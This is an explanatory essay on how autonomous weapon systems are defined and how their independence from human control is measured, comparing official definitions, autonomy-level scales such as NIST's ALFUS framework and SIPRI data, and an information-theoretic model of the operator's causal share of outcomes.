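# Autonomy in weapon systems as independence from human agency, and the moral significance of human control

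## What does it mean for a weapon to be independent of human agency?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, can select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. They have spent much of that time discussing what counts as an autonomous weapon. The definition matters because a ban, a testing rule or a promise not to build autonomous weapons applies only to the weapons that fit it.

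Human agency is the capacity of people to form intentions, act on reasons and answer for what they do. Three examples show how hard it is to say when a weapon works independently of human agency. Soldiers bury an anti-tank mine in a road and leave, and days or years later the weight of a vehicle sets it off. A crew launches a fire-and-forget missile toward an area where it expects enemy tanks. After launch, a sensor in the missile's nose, called the seeker, searches the ground for a pattern like a tank's and steers the missile into what it finds. A pilot in a ground station flies an armed drone by video, picks out a truck and fires. No one is acting when the mine explodes or when the missile homes in on one tank rather than another. The drone's pilot acts at every step, even if the fighting is a continent away.

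### Six definitions, three weapons

*A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collects twelve official definitions from states and international bodies. Some define the weapons by the absence of a human operator, others by their capacity to learn, their lethality, or the impossibility of recalling them.

The American definition is the usual starting point. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which specialists cite as Directive 3000.09, counts a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version had "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the department had dropped "human" but that its glossary defines an operator as a person, so the meaning barely changed.

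The directive also has a category of semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. The same fire-and-forget missile can therefore be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how the crew uses it. If the crew has seen four tanks and times the launch so that, in all probability, only those four will be in the seeker's view when it switches on, the missile is semi-autonomous. If the crew fires it into a valley to hit whatever tank of a particular model turns up, it is autonomous.

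The piloted drone is not autonomous under the directive, since its pilot selects the targets. Even if onboard software finds vehicles, tracks them and points them out, the drone is only semi-autonomous as long as the pilot still selects the targets. The directive does not cover mines, although a mine arguably fits the wording of the definition. These categories may soon change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense about the risks of rushing the update.

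The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the laws of war, defined an autonomous weapon in 2016 as any weapon with autonomy in its "critical functions", meaning selecting and attacking targets. Autonomy in navigation, refuelling or take-off does not count. The Red Cross spells out selection as searching for, detecting, identifying, tracking and selecting, which avoids an ambiguity that the political scientist Heather Roff found in the American text. "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?" Roff asked in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology. If selecting does not include detecting, then presumably a person still does the detecting, and the weapon is less independent than it looks. The Red Cross definition covers the missile but not the piloted drone. The philosophers Lundgren and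 Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, read it as covering the mine too.

Britain's 2017 doctrine instead reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", a phrase that Air University's *So, Just What Is a Killer Robot* traces back to 2011. None of the three weapons has this capability. The doctrine also stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them, but under this definition it had nothing to give up. Britain has since replaced the document with a softer one.

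Taddeo and Blanchard propose their own definition, drawn from computer science. An autonomous weapon is an artificial agent that can change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal, in a changing environment, without another agent intervening. People deploy it to exert physical force, and it can identify, select or attack a target unaided. An internal state is a system's configuration at a given moment. A missile that passes from searching to tracking to its final dive without help has changed state twice, so it appears to qualify. A crude heat-seeker that only ever turns toward the hottest spot would be a harder case. The mine does not qualify because its explosion is simply the effect of a trigger and it pursues no goal, so Taddeo and Blanchard class it as "automatic". The drone does not qualify as long as the pilot both identifies the target and fires. Read literally, though, the "or"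 in "identify, select or attack" would include a piloted drone whose software recognises targets by itself.

The expert group that meets under the Geneva convention settled on wording in 2026, and 128 countries accepted it that September, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). As Lundgren and Wood quote it, the wording covers only weapons that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A missile that kills a tank crew fits this description. The mine fits only if a fuse that yields to a heavy weight can be said to "identify" a tank.

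In November 2026, Lundgren and Wood proposed what they call a base definition. It covers any "machine-based" weapon that, when working properly and once someone has activated it, "can identify, select, and engage targets without contemporaneous human input". They mean it to be about as broad as the American and Red Cross texts, with further terms added for each purpose.

| Definition | Anti-tank mine | Missile that finds its own target | Remotely piloted drone |
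|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Department of Defense, 2023 | Outside the directive | Autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on use | Not autonomous |
| Red Cross, 2016 | Autonomous, on a broad reading | Autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Britain, 2017 | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Taddeo and Blanchard | Automatic only | Autonomous, in most designs | Not autonomous |
| UN expert group, 2026 | Unclear | Autonomous, if people die | Not autonomous |
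| Lundgren and Wood | Autonomous, on a broad reading | Autonomous | Not autonomous |

The mine shows how these definitions differ more clearly than the drone does. Once the soldiers have left, no weapon gets less human attention than a mine, yet on Taddeo and Blanchard's account it is not autonomous. The American and Red Cross definitions depend on whether a person is missing from the attack, while Taddeo and Blanchard's also depends on how complex the machine's internal processes are. A weapon can have much of one property and little of the other.

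### Too broad or too demanding

Lundgren and Wood call the American and Red Cross approach the "standard view" and think it is too broad. It covers weapons that have existed for decades, such as anti-radiation missiles, which home in on enemy radar, and systems that shoot down incoming missiles. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) likewise observes that the predominant definition includes mundane weapons as well as futuristic ones. Lundgren and Wood add the newer example of a chatbot that picks out foreign internet users and sends them tailored propaganda. The chatbot also "selects" and "engages" targets without human intervention, and a term that groups it with a missile-armed drone is of little use to a regulator.

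They also have two narrower complaints about the standard wording. It isn't limited to machines, so it could cover the bats that American researchers fitted with incendiary devices in the Second World War, attack dogs, or even soldiers, whom military theorists sometimes describe as parts of a larger system. And because it refers to what a weapon *can* do, a broken weapon might fall outside the rules until someone repairs it. Their own version therefore includes the terms "machine-based" and "if properly functioning".

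These two complaints seem minor. Lawyers are unlikely to read a rule on weapon systems as a rule on infantry, and people ordinarily say that a car can do a hundred miles an hour even when it has a flat tyre. The complaint about breadth is more serious, although it applies more to the definition than to the American policy built around it, which explicitly excludes mines and cyberspace capabilities. Breadth is also useful. The Red Cross wanted a definition that covered some existing weapons so that people could examine what makes those weapons acceptable and apply the lesson to new ones.

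Demanding definitions, by contrast, can exclude too much. Taddeo and Blanchard object that Britain's threshold described machines that no one had or was likely to build, and so left the weapons actually under development without a category. France similarly described lethal autonomous weapons in 2016 as future systems that "do not currently exist". A state can sincerely renounce weapons defined this way and still field increasingly capable ones that select their own targets.

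Lundgren and Wood make a similar objection to Taddeo and Blanchard's definition. In their view, an "agent" is something that can take responsibility for its choices, so a definition that requires an artificial agent applies only to science fiction. They also object to restricting the definition to physical force, which leaves out weapons that jam signals or attack software. Their other objection is that whether something counts as an autonomous weapon depends on the purpose of its deployment. A missile-armed drone sent only to observe would stop being an autonomous weapon during that flight, and a self-driving car that an insurgent sends through the gates of a base would become one.

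Lundgren and Wood's most serious objection is that defining autonomous weapons as self-modifying makes them illegal by definition, which settles the legal question in advance. International law requires states to review new weapons before using them, and forbids weapons that no one can direct at a specific military objective. A weapon that rewrote its own programming in the field could hardly pass such a review, because it would no longer be the weapon the reviewers had tested.

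This objection mostly misreads Taddeo and Blanchard. They write that an autonomous weapon "may also" be able to change the rules by which it moves from one state to another, so learning is optional. They require a change of internal state, and they say explicitly that a system running on fixed rules can meet that requirement, as a missile does when it switches from searching to tracking. They also use "agent" in the computer science sense, which doesn't imply that the weapon can be held legally responsible. The points about jamming and purpose do hold. Taddeo and Blanchard are also right to complain that the American and Red Cross texts don't mention learning, although learning is what makes the newer weapons hardest to predict.

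Lundgren and Wood conclude that no single definition will serve every purpose. Their base definition describes a weapon with autonomy of level *n*, in functions *x*, *y* and *z*, against people or against objects, and leaves these terms to be specified for each purpose. A treaty on weapons that target people would specify them differently from a manual on missile defence. This approach is sensible, but someone must still say what it means for a weapon to have autonomy in a function.

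### Acting unaided and choosing one's own ends

Part of the difficulty is that "autonomy" has two meanings. Moral philosophers use it for moral autonomy, the capacity of a being to govern itself by choosing its own ends, weighing reasons for and against them, and bearing blame for the choice. Engineers mean something much less demanding. Roff, whom Lundgren and Wood quote, describes machine autonomy as the ability to act "without someone or something immediately directing that action", which even a dishwasher has to some degree.

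Taddeo and Blanchard draw on a theory of artificial agents that fits the engineers' view of autonomy. In this theory, developed by Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, an autonomous agent's behaviour tends toward certain results. The agent takes in information about its surroundings and interprets it, whereas a simpler device, such as a mine, only receives a push. The agent also orients itself toward some stimuli and ignores others, and it has internal states that develop partly by their own principles and shape what it does next. A missile with a good seeker has all of these features to a modest degree. It carries a stored pattern of a tank, filters out trees and trucks, and behaves differently once it has a match. On this account, the agent need not have chosen the results its behaviour tends toward. Castelfranchi and Falcone allow that a designer put them there, as happened with the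 missile.

So a weapon can have a great deal of technical independence but no moral autonomy. The missile does not judge whether the war is just or the tank worth destroying. Israel's delegation in Geneva argued in 2018 that no one should regard autonomous weapons as "deciding" anything, because people make the decisions about weapons. Lundgren and Wood agree that machines execute processes and, so far, do not make choices.

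The distinction answers the worry that calling a weapon autonomous makes it a moral agent that could take over the soldier's responsibility. It leaves a second worry unanswered, because in the valley nobody chose this tank over that one. Independence from human agency, in the sense at issue for weapons, is a gap in what people contribute, and that gap can exist even when no other agent fills it.

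### Independent in what, from whom, and when

A claim that a weapon is independent is incomplete unless it specifies which system is independent, for which task, of which people, and during which period. Each of the definitions specifies some of these and leaves the reader to guess the rest, which explains much of the disagreement among them.

Whether a weapon is independent of human agency depends partly on what counts as the system. It could be the missile alone, or the missile together with the launcher, the data link and the software that proposed the target area. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, expects autonomy to be found increasingly in networks of connected platforms rather than in single weapons, with some platforms suggesting plans to commanders long before anyone fires. A missile that strikes only the coordinates a person typed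 in does not choose its target independently. But if the person copied those coordinates from a program's recommendation without checking them, the larger system may have chosen the target independently, even though no part of it looks independent on its own.

Lundgren and Wood recommend stating a weapon's autonomy function by function, citing the engineer Panos Antsaklis, for whom autonomy is always autonomy with respect to certain goals. American officers divide an attack into finding a target, fixing its position, tracking it, targeting it, engaging it and assessing the result. A weapon may do some of these unaided and others not at all. Which ones it does unaided also matters, since software that follows a vehicle a person has already identified raises fewer worries than software that finds the vehicle and leaves a person to follow it. The Red Cross's critical functions are one way of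 specifying the task, and they explain why a drone that flies itself home after losing its radio link is not an autonomous weapon.

When writers call a weapon independent, the detail they most often omit is which people it is independent of. In the American directive, these are the operators, the people who run the weapon. France's 2016 text went much further and required the absence of any link with the military chain of command. A missile that takes no input from its crew after launch is independent in the American sense but far from independent in the French one, because commanders chose to send it and chose what it would look for. A reader who takes "without human intervention" in the French sense will be alarmed by weapons that navies have carried for decades.

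People can control a weapon while it is operating or before they release it. They exercise contemporaneous control by approving an attack, steering the weapon or stopping it, and prior control by choosing the weapon, the kind of target, the area, the duration and the conditions of use. Lundgren and Wood's definition covers only "contemporaneous human input", and a weapon can lack all such input yet still operate within tight limits that people set an hour earlier. The Dutch government included both features in its 2017 definition, under which an autonomous weapon attacks targets that match predefined criteria, after a human decides to deploy it knowing that no one can stop the attack once it is under way. That same year, Norway declined to call existing weapons fully autonomous if they worked within narrow enough limits of space and time.

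People often describe contemporaneous control in terms of a loop. A person is *in* the loop if the weapon cannot attack until the person acts, as with the drone and its pilot. A person is *on* the loop if the weapon attacks by itself but the person can override it. Ship defences against incoming missiles often work this way, and the U.S. Department of Defense calls such systems operator-supervised autonomous weapons. A person is *off* the loop, or out of it, if the person can neither authorize nor override an attack once the weapon is released, as with the mine after soldiers bury it. These terms fit poorly when a crew fires a missile at a particular tank it has seen. The crew chose the target, which suggests that it is in the loop, but after launch it can neither confirm the attack nor call it off.

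The four blanks make that missile easier to describe. Suppose that planners load the pattern of one model of tank into the seeker, draw a search area two kilometres across, and set the missile to destroy itself if it finds nothing within ten minutes. An operator then launches the missile, which has no radio link. Between launch and impact, the missile is independent of the operator for the task of picking out a tank. An operator who changes their mind in the fourth minute can't affect what it does. But the missile is never independent of the planners, because their earlier decisions shape what it does until it explodes. It would have hit something else if they had loaded a different pattern, and it might have hit nothing if they had drawn the area a little further north.

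Even a bullet depends on whoever aimed it, and a mine depends on the soldiers who chose the road, so dependence on planners has to be a matter of degree. If a single tank stands in the search area and the planners know it, they have in effect picked that tank. If the area holds forty vehicles that they have never seen, they have picked only a category, and which vehicle is hit depends on the seeker and the traffic. Engineers have proposed numerical scales for such differences. The connection also weakens with time. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks, which reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes before. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the formation the officers selected no longer exists. It is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt the tanks one by one, and Tan thinks that doing so would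 arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original choice.

Most people who object to autonomous weapons say that humans must stay in control. They may value human control itself, whether people exercise it beforehand or at the time, or they may want the weapon to do less without people. They may also want both as a means to something else, such as a considered human judgment behind each death or a person who can fairly be held responsible for it. When a weapon kills someone whom no one specifically chose, which of these is missing, and which of them justifies a rule?

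## How can a weapon's degree of independence be measured?

Limiting a weapon's independence, or arguing that more of it is worse, requires a way to tell how much a weapon has. Lundgren and Wood leave the level *n* in their definition open and suggest only a sliding scale from merely automatic devices to full moral agents. The anti-tank mine belongs near the bottom of that scale, but it would be at the top if weapons were ranked by how little people do.

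*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) reports that there is still no universally accepted standard or benchmark for deciding whether a weapon is fully autonomous. Engineers have been developing scales for measuring machine independence since the 1970s, mostly for purposes other than arms control, and people who want to grade weapons have largely borrowed from these scales.

### From one ladder to four

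The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people control remote underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. It divides the work between person and computer into ten levels. In the wording that later became standard, the computer gives no help at level 1. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4, and the person decides. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7 it acts without asking. It informs the person afterwards in every case at level 7, only on request at level 8, and at its own discretion at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

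Much of the argument about weapons concerns the step from level 5 to level 6. A drone whose software proposes a target and waits for the pilot's approval is at level 5. A ship's missile defence that fires unless an operator cancels is at level 6, and a fire-and-forget missile is at level 10 from launch to impact. The scale is too coarse for weapons at level 6, which covers both a veto window of two seconds and one of two minutes. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the system reports after an attack, when the report can affect only later attacks.

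A single number also misdescribes a weapon that needs different amounts of human help for different tasks. For example, an armed drone might plan its route and avoid obstacles unaided but need an operator's approval to fire. Its navigation would be at level 10 and its firing at level 5, and the average of 7.5 would describe neither. People told only the higher number would be alarmed about a weapon that cannot fire by itself, while those told only the lower one would not learn that it flies without a pilot.

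Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, addressed part of this problem by giving a system separate grades for acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An air-defence system might score high on acquiring and analysing radar signals and on guiding the interceptor, but 5 on choosing whether to fire. Separate grades can also distinguish between two weapons that both require approval. One operator may approve a strike after watching raw video, while another sees only a symbol that software has labelled hostile. The two systems get the same grade for choosing but very different grades for analysis. Automation also affects the operator's job because, as Parasuraman and colleagues put it, it "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

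Their four functions are stages within a task, so the drone that flies alone and fires on approval still needs separate grades for flying and for attacking. American officers divide an attack into six steps, and grading all four stages for each step would produce twenty-four numbers per weapon. Those numbers would be informative, but few negotiators would want to write a limit in that form. Shorter scales have remained in use for this reason. The roboticist Noel Sharkey later proposed one for human supervision of weapons. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites the car industry's levels of driving automation as evidence that such a scale can serve as a basis for regulation in a safety-critical field.

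### Independence in context

A working group at the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made the most elaborate attempt to measure the independence of unmanned machines. Its members, who came from government laboratories, developers and military users, began meeting in 2003 and took the Army's planned family of robotic vehicles as their main test case. They published their results in the *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007). The group first called its central concept "levels of autonomy" but renamed it "contextual autonomous capability" because it had come to doubt that independence from people meant much without context.

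The framework therefore has three axes: human independence, mission complexity and environmental complexity. The first is what people ordinarily mean by a level of autonomy. Mission complexity rises with the number of subtasks, the amount of planning on the move, the need to cooperate with others and the knowledge that the task requires. Environmental complexity rises with obstacles, bad weather, jamming and an enemy who changes the surroundings. One proposed measure of environmental complexity divides the number of moves open to the machine by the number that would serve its mission. The ratio is 1 in an empty field, where every move serves the mission, and infinite where no move does. The group recognized that this measure was incomplete, because a wide bridge and a narrow one can have the same ratio.

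NIST used a washing machine to explain why it wanted all three axes. A washing machine needs nobody during a wash cycle because it does one simple task in a closed drum. Engineers therefore do not regard it as highly autonomous.

To score human independence, an evaluator looks at five things:

- the share of mission time during which people intervene
- the share of the mission plan that people made in advance
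- the level at which the operator gives orders, from steering individual movements, through setting a route, up to assigning a whole mission
- the operator's workload
- who starts communication, from a machine that leaves people to decide what it should communicate up to one that finds the right person and negotiates

The group also considered adding Sheridan's levels as a further metric.

The simplest summary of the framework pairs the time people spend intervening with the kind of order they give. Near level 1, the machine follows waypoints and a person interacts with it for 66 to 95 per cent of the mission. Around level 4, the person approves decisions and sets tactical goals, and the share is 36 to 65 per cent. Around level 7, the person sets only strategic goals, and the share falls to between 6 and 35 per cent. At level 10, it approaches zero.

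NIST suggested that where people and machines share the initiative, evaluators might measure intervention time as neglect tolerance, the time a robot keeps performing acceptably after its operator turns to something else. A robot that needs attention for time *I* and can then be neglected for time *N* takes up *I* / (*I* + *N*) of its operator's time. If it needs two minutes of attention and then works acceptably for eight, it takes up 2/10, or 20 per cent, so one person could in principle look after five such robots in turn.

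Neglect tolerance is a better measure than intervention time alone because it excludes time when a robot is left unattended but does its job badly. However, it depends on how someone defines acceptable performance. Soldiers can neglect a mine for years if acceptable performance means exploding under any heavy vehicle, but only until the first civilian lorry turns onto the road if it means destroying enemy vehicles and no others.

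The evaluator breaks the mission into tasks and subtasks, scores each of the smallest subtasks on every metric, multiplies the scores by weights, and averages the results level by level until each axis has one number. In NIST's example of a reconnaissance mission, the subtask of moving to a standoff position scored 6 and 8 on two metrics with weights of 1 and 1.2, which gave (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8. An ordinary weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and give about 7.1. Under NIST's formula, a subtask with 10 on both metrics would score 11. The group had not settled what the weights should add up to, and for the time being it told users to count a metric fully or leave it out.

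### A mine, a loitering munition and a drone

This invented example applies the method to three weapons. A mine lies armed in a road for a month. A loitering munition, a small drone with a built-in warhead, circles over an area for two hours looking for enemy radars and dives into one if it finds one. Its operator attends to it for twelve minutes. A remotely piloted drone flies for ten hours and occupies its pilot for nine of those hours.

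The weapons scored below fit NIST's framework only loosely. NIST counted "unattended munitions" as unmanned systems but excluded missiles, rockets, their submunitions and artillery. It also required a system to be "powered", which a simple pressure mine is not. A loitering munition falls between a drone and a missile. The scores are made up for illustration. In the first five rows, 10 means that people contribute least, and in the two complexity rows it means most complex.

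| Invented scores, 0 to 10 | Anti-tank mine | Loitering munition | Remotely piloted drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission time without intervention | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Share of the plan made by the machine | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Level at which people give orders | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Freedom from operator workload | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Machine starts communication | left out | 6 | 2 |
| **Human independence (average)** | **7.5** | **6.4** | **1.4** |
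| Mission complexity | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Environmental complexity | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **Sum of the three axes** | **9.5** | **16.4** | **15.4** |

The mine scores as the most independent of the three weapons. Nobody intervenes or attends to it, and its one order, to block the road, is very general. It loses points only because soldiers made the whole plan. As with the washing machine, the other two axes show that the task is trivial and that the mine detects nothing of its surroundings except weight.

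The ranking is fragile, though, because three defensible ways of handling the same fifteen cells give three different orders. The mine comes first when communication is left out, on the ground that a mine has no channel for it. Scoring the mine 0 for communication instead would bring its average to 6.0 and put the loitering munition first. NIST also suggested that in some cases the lowest score might be a better guide than the average, since a machine that perceives badly cannot make up for it by planning well. On lowest scores, the loitering munition gets 3, the drone 1 and the mine 0.

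Adding up the scores on the three axes makes things worse, because a difficult mission in difficult surroundings can make up for a lack of independence. The drone, whose pilot picks every target, scores only one point less than a weapon that picks its own. Anyone worried about machines choosing whom to attack would reject that trade-off. NIST gave a similar example, in which three quite different designs have scores that all sum to 15, and left open whether the sum means anything. The group generally thought that a single index would probably oversimplify, and it kept the three axes separate, though it conceded that they overlap.

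Human independence is hard to measure even on its own. NIST described it as increasing with a machine's ability to sense, analyse, plan and act for itself, and said that how to measure those abilities was an open issue. It had no agreed way to tell low operator workload from medium, and wondered whether to count screens, mouse clicks or how long operators could look away from the display. Participants also kept asking whether an ant is as autonomous as a robot when both work entirely alone. NIST tentatively answered that the two might share a level on the human-independence axis but differ on the other axes.

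A clearer approach is to separate independence from ability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify AI software that acts on a user's behalf, reports that in 2025 Feng and colleagues defined autonomy as the degree to which an agent acts without its user's involvement, and capability as how well it performs on tests. By these definitions, a mine can consistently be described as both highly autonomous and barely capable. The distinction also suits the moral debate, in which some people object to weapons acting without human involvement and others object to weapons performing badly.

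### Grading the weapons that exist

Two datasets from the 2010s grade real weapons. *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) describes Heather Roff's list of 284 deployed systems made by leading manufacturers in Russia, China, the United States, France and Germany. The Red Cross had asked for such data because delegates in Geneva kept referring to the same two or three weapons. Roff recorded whether each system had each of about twenty capacities, such as navigation, homing, target identification and firing. She combined these into three indices: self-mobility for movement, self-direction for identifying targets, and self-determination for setting goals, planning and communicating. Most "smart" weapons scored high on the first two, and few if any had self-determination.

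This result is more useful than an overall score because it shows that deployed weapons are independent in moving and finding targets, while people still set the goals. Roff also saw a trend toward systems that could update plans while deployed and carry out "vaguer tasks". A limitation of yes-or-no coding is that a seeker that recognises one radar signal and one that sorts a crowded harbour into warships and ferries may both get a "yes" for target identification.

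The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) used a broader dataset for *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017). In April of that year, the dataset covered 381 systems, of which 175 were armed, 195 were unarmed and 11 were of unclear status. Autonomy was most common in movement. Of the 336 mobile systems, 277 could direct their own motion in some way, although most of those described as navigating autonomously only followed coordinates that an operator had entered.

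At least 154 systems had some autonomy in targeting. SIPRI sorted them by what people still did:

| What people still do in targeting | Systems |
|---|---|
| Decide on the attack, with software as a decision aid | 50 |
| Use the software as a decision aid, but possibly not for every attack | 31 |
| Need not take a direct part in the attack | 49 |
| Receive target information from a system with no known weapons | 24 |

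The 49 systems most resemble autonomous weapons as the United States and the Red Cross define them. Most of them protected ships, bases or vehicles from incoming projectiles, generally with a person supervising, and crews used the autonomous mode only when an attack left too little time for a human response. All 49 can attack without direct human involvement, but the count does not show how often any of them did.

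SIPRI did not claim to be comprehensive. It concentrated on large arms-producing countries, relied on open sources, and left out guided munitions such as cruise missiles and torpedoes because mapping them would have required a separate study. Its count therefore excludes missiles that find tanks on their own. The figures are also old and predate changes brought by the war in Ukraine. SIPRI found machine learning for target recognition only in experiments. Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, cites a 2023 *New Scientist* report that Ukraine was using drones in an autonomous attack mode.

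SIPRI concluded from its own exercise that treating autonomy as a general attribute of a weapon is "imprecise and potentially misleading". It recommended that diplomats discuss autonomy in particular functions and stop debating at what level a whole system becomes autonomous.

### The case against levels

The Pentagon's scientific advisers had already rejected levels of autonomy altogether. For *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a Defense Science Board task force reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of these levels. Its co-chairs called the studies "not particularly helpful" to design and in some ways counter-productive, because they drew attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. The studies also wrongly implied that machine intelligence comes in discrete levels, and that engineers could build a vehicle to work at one level for an entire mission.

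The board proposed that designers instead state which mental tasks people will do and which the computer will do, at each level of command and in each phase of the mission, and make the trade-offs visible. The board used "autonomy" to mean the automation of a particular function within programmed limits, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*.

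The board was advising people who build and buy machines, and it wanted the Pentagon to use more autonomy. A scale that doesn't help anyone design a drone might still help an inspector compare two of them. But the objection about phases applies to inspectors too. A loitering munition may fly for an hour under its operator's supervision, lose its radio link and attack five minutes later. A single level for the whole flight would obscure how independent the weapon was when it attacked, which is what matters. NIST distinguished a machine's nominal level from its level at a given instant for much the same reason, but didn't settle how to define either.

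Other critics deny that autonomy has degrees. *Coming to Terms* (Newman, 2020), an article in a helicopter-industry magazine, argues that a machine is either supervised or unsupervised in any given task. The task is supervised, and so not autonomous, when a person is watching and is able and willing to step in. If the person could step in but isn't watching, the task is autonomous. "Partial autonomy" then only means that a mission mixes supervised and unsupervised tasks. On this view, the developer supplies automation and the user grants autonomy, so whether a machine is autonomous depends on how it is used on a particular occasion. The two datasets record what weapons can do, so they could not capture autonomy in this sense.

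Newman is right that the same ship defence can be more or less independent depending on whether anyone is at the console. The strict division between supervised and unsupervised is less convincing, because the ability to intervene comes in degrees. An operator with two seconds to stop an interceptor is watching and willing to intervene, but barely able to.

The engineer David Kaber, as Schraagen explains, rejects levels of autonomy on different grounds. Kaber holds that an autonomous agent must be able to survive in its environment, work without help from others, and govern itself by defining goals and forming a strategy. Because it must do well on all three, he considers "semi-autonomous" a misnomer. The automatic guns that defend ships at close range pass the first two tests but fail the third, so they are automated rather than autonomous. A mine would presumably fail the third test too.

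By this standard, as by Britain's old definition, no present-day weapon is autonomous. Schraagen prefers the term "bounded autonomy" and would ask how tightly people have set the bounds. On this view, a guided missile with a single target differs only in degree from a loitering munition that may attack anything of a general class, because people set the parameters of both. An evaluator could grade that difference by how much the planners left open, which is more when the search area holds forty vehicles than when it holds one tank.

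Engineers still propose new scales of autonomy. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025) presents one for satellites and their ground systems. At its third level, software handles faults and risks without human approval but must submit plans for the whole mission to a person. Like a single rating for a drone that flies itself but needs approval to fire, this level puts two functions with different degrees of independence under one label. For software agents, Feng and colleagues named five levels after the user's remaining role, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts their scale. The levels range from the user as operator, who directs every action, to the user as observer, who can only monitor. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) lists other approaches, including grading agents by how long their tasks would take a person, and explores assessing an agent by inspecting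 its code. Code inspection would also be useful to arms inspectors, but states rarely show one another the code in their weapons.

### What can be ranked

Some comparisons need no agreement about weights. If two loitering munitions are identical except that one needs human approval before it dives, the other is more independent, and no choice of weights could reverse that. The same is true of any weapon for which people do less than they do for another in at least one function at some stage, and no more in any other. Many practical questions have this form, such as whether a weapon becomes more independent after a software update or when its crew switches off the approval step.

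No measurement will show which of two weapons is more independent overall if each needs less from people in a different respect. A mine goes unattended for longer than a loitering munition, but the munition does more of the work of finding a target. Someone clearing a former battlefield has reason to care most about how long a weapon goes unattended, while someone worried about software mistaking a school bus for a missile launcher has reason to care most about how it finds targets, so they can rank the two weapons differently even if they agree on every score.

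Hours without intervention are a quantity, so one weapon can go unattended for twice as long as another, but autonomy levels give only an order. Level 8 is not twice level 4, and the step from 5 to 6 may not be as large as the step from 8 to 9. NIST acknowledged that the gaps between its levels might be unequal, and some participants suggested a logarithmic scale. Averaging such levels treats the gaps as equal without evidence. A rule can avoid this problem by setting a limit for one function, such as requiring a person's approval before a weapon starts an attack.

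Even a perfect score on that function would not distinguish an operator who approves every target the software proposes from one who rejects half of them, because both weapons would be at level 5. Telling them apart requires measuring how much the operator changes the outcome.

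## How much does the human operator contribute to the outcome?

One way to tell a careful operator from one who approves everything is to ask how much of the outcome came from the person. Douer and Meyer (2018) quantify this share in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, using autonomous weapons as their example. They call it causal responsibility, meaning a person's actual contribution to what happens, which can be small even when the person's formal duties and legal liability are large.

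### From uncertainty to a share

The model uses entropy, a measure from information theory of how uncertain an observer is about a result before seeing it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Tossing a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0, since the observer already knows the result, and tossing a biased coin falls in between. Entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all possible results, where *p* is the probability of each result.

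For a weapon, let Z be the outcome (attack or no attack) and Y the machine's verdict on the target. Douer and Meyer define the operator's share as

**share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)**

H(Z) is the total uncertainty about the outcome. H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once the machine's verdict is known. The general version of the formula uses the uncertainty that remains once everything the machine measured, inferred and recommended is known. Because the outcome in the model depends only on the machine and the person, the formula attributes this remaining uncertainty to the person.

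Suppose a system recommends attack in half of all cases, and the operator departs from its advice 5 per cent of the time, whether it recommends attack or not. Attacks still happen in half of all cases, so H(Z) is 1 bit. An observer who has seen the advice can predict the outcome with 95 per cent confidence. The remaining uncertainty is −(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05), or about 0.29 bits, so the operator's share is about 0.29.

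An operator who always agrees with the system scores 0, because the advice determines the outcome. A score of 1 means that knowing the advice doesn't help to predict the outcome. The score rises steeply at first and so differs from the percentage of decisions that the operator changed. An operator who overrules 10 per cent of the advice scores 0.47, and one who overrules 20 per cent scores 0.72.

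The operator's share also depends on the situation. If the system recommends attack in only one case in a hundred, and the operator still departs from its advice 5 per cent of the time whether that advice is to attack or to hold back, the share rises from 0.29 to about 0.89. This is because about 50 of the 59 attacks in every thousand cases would now go against the system's advice. So nobody can judge an operator's diligence from this share without knowing which situations the system was assessing.

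### A better machine leaves the person less to add

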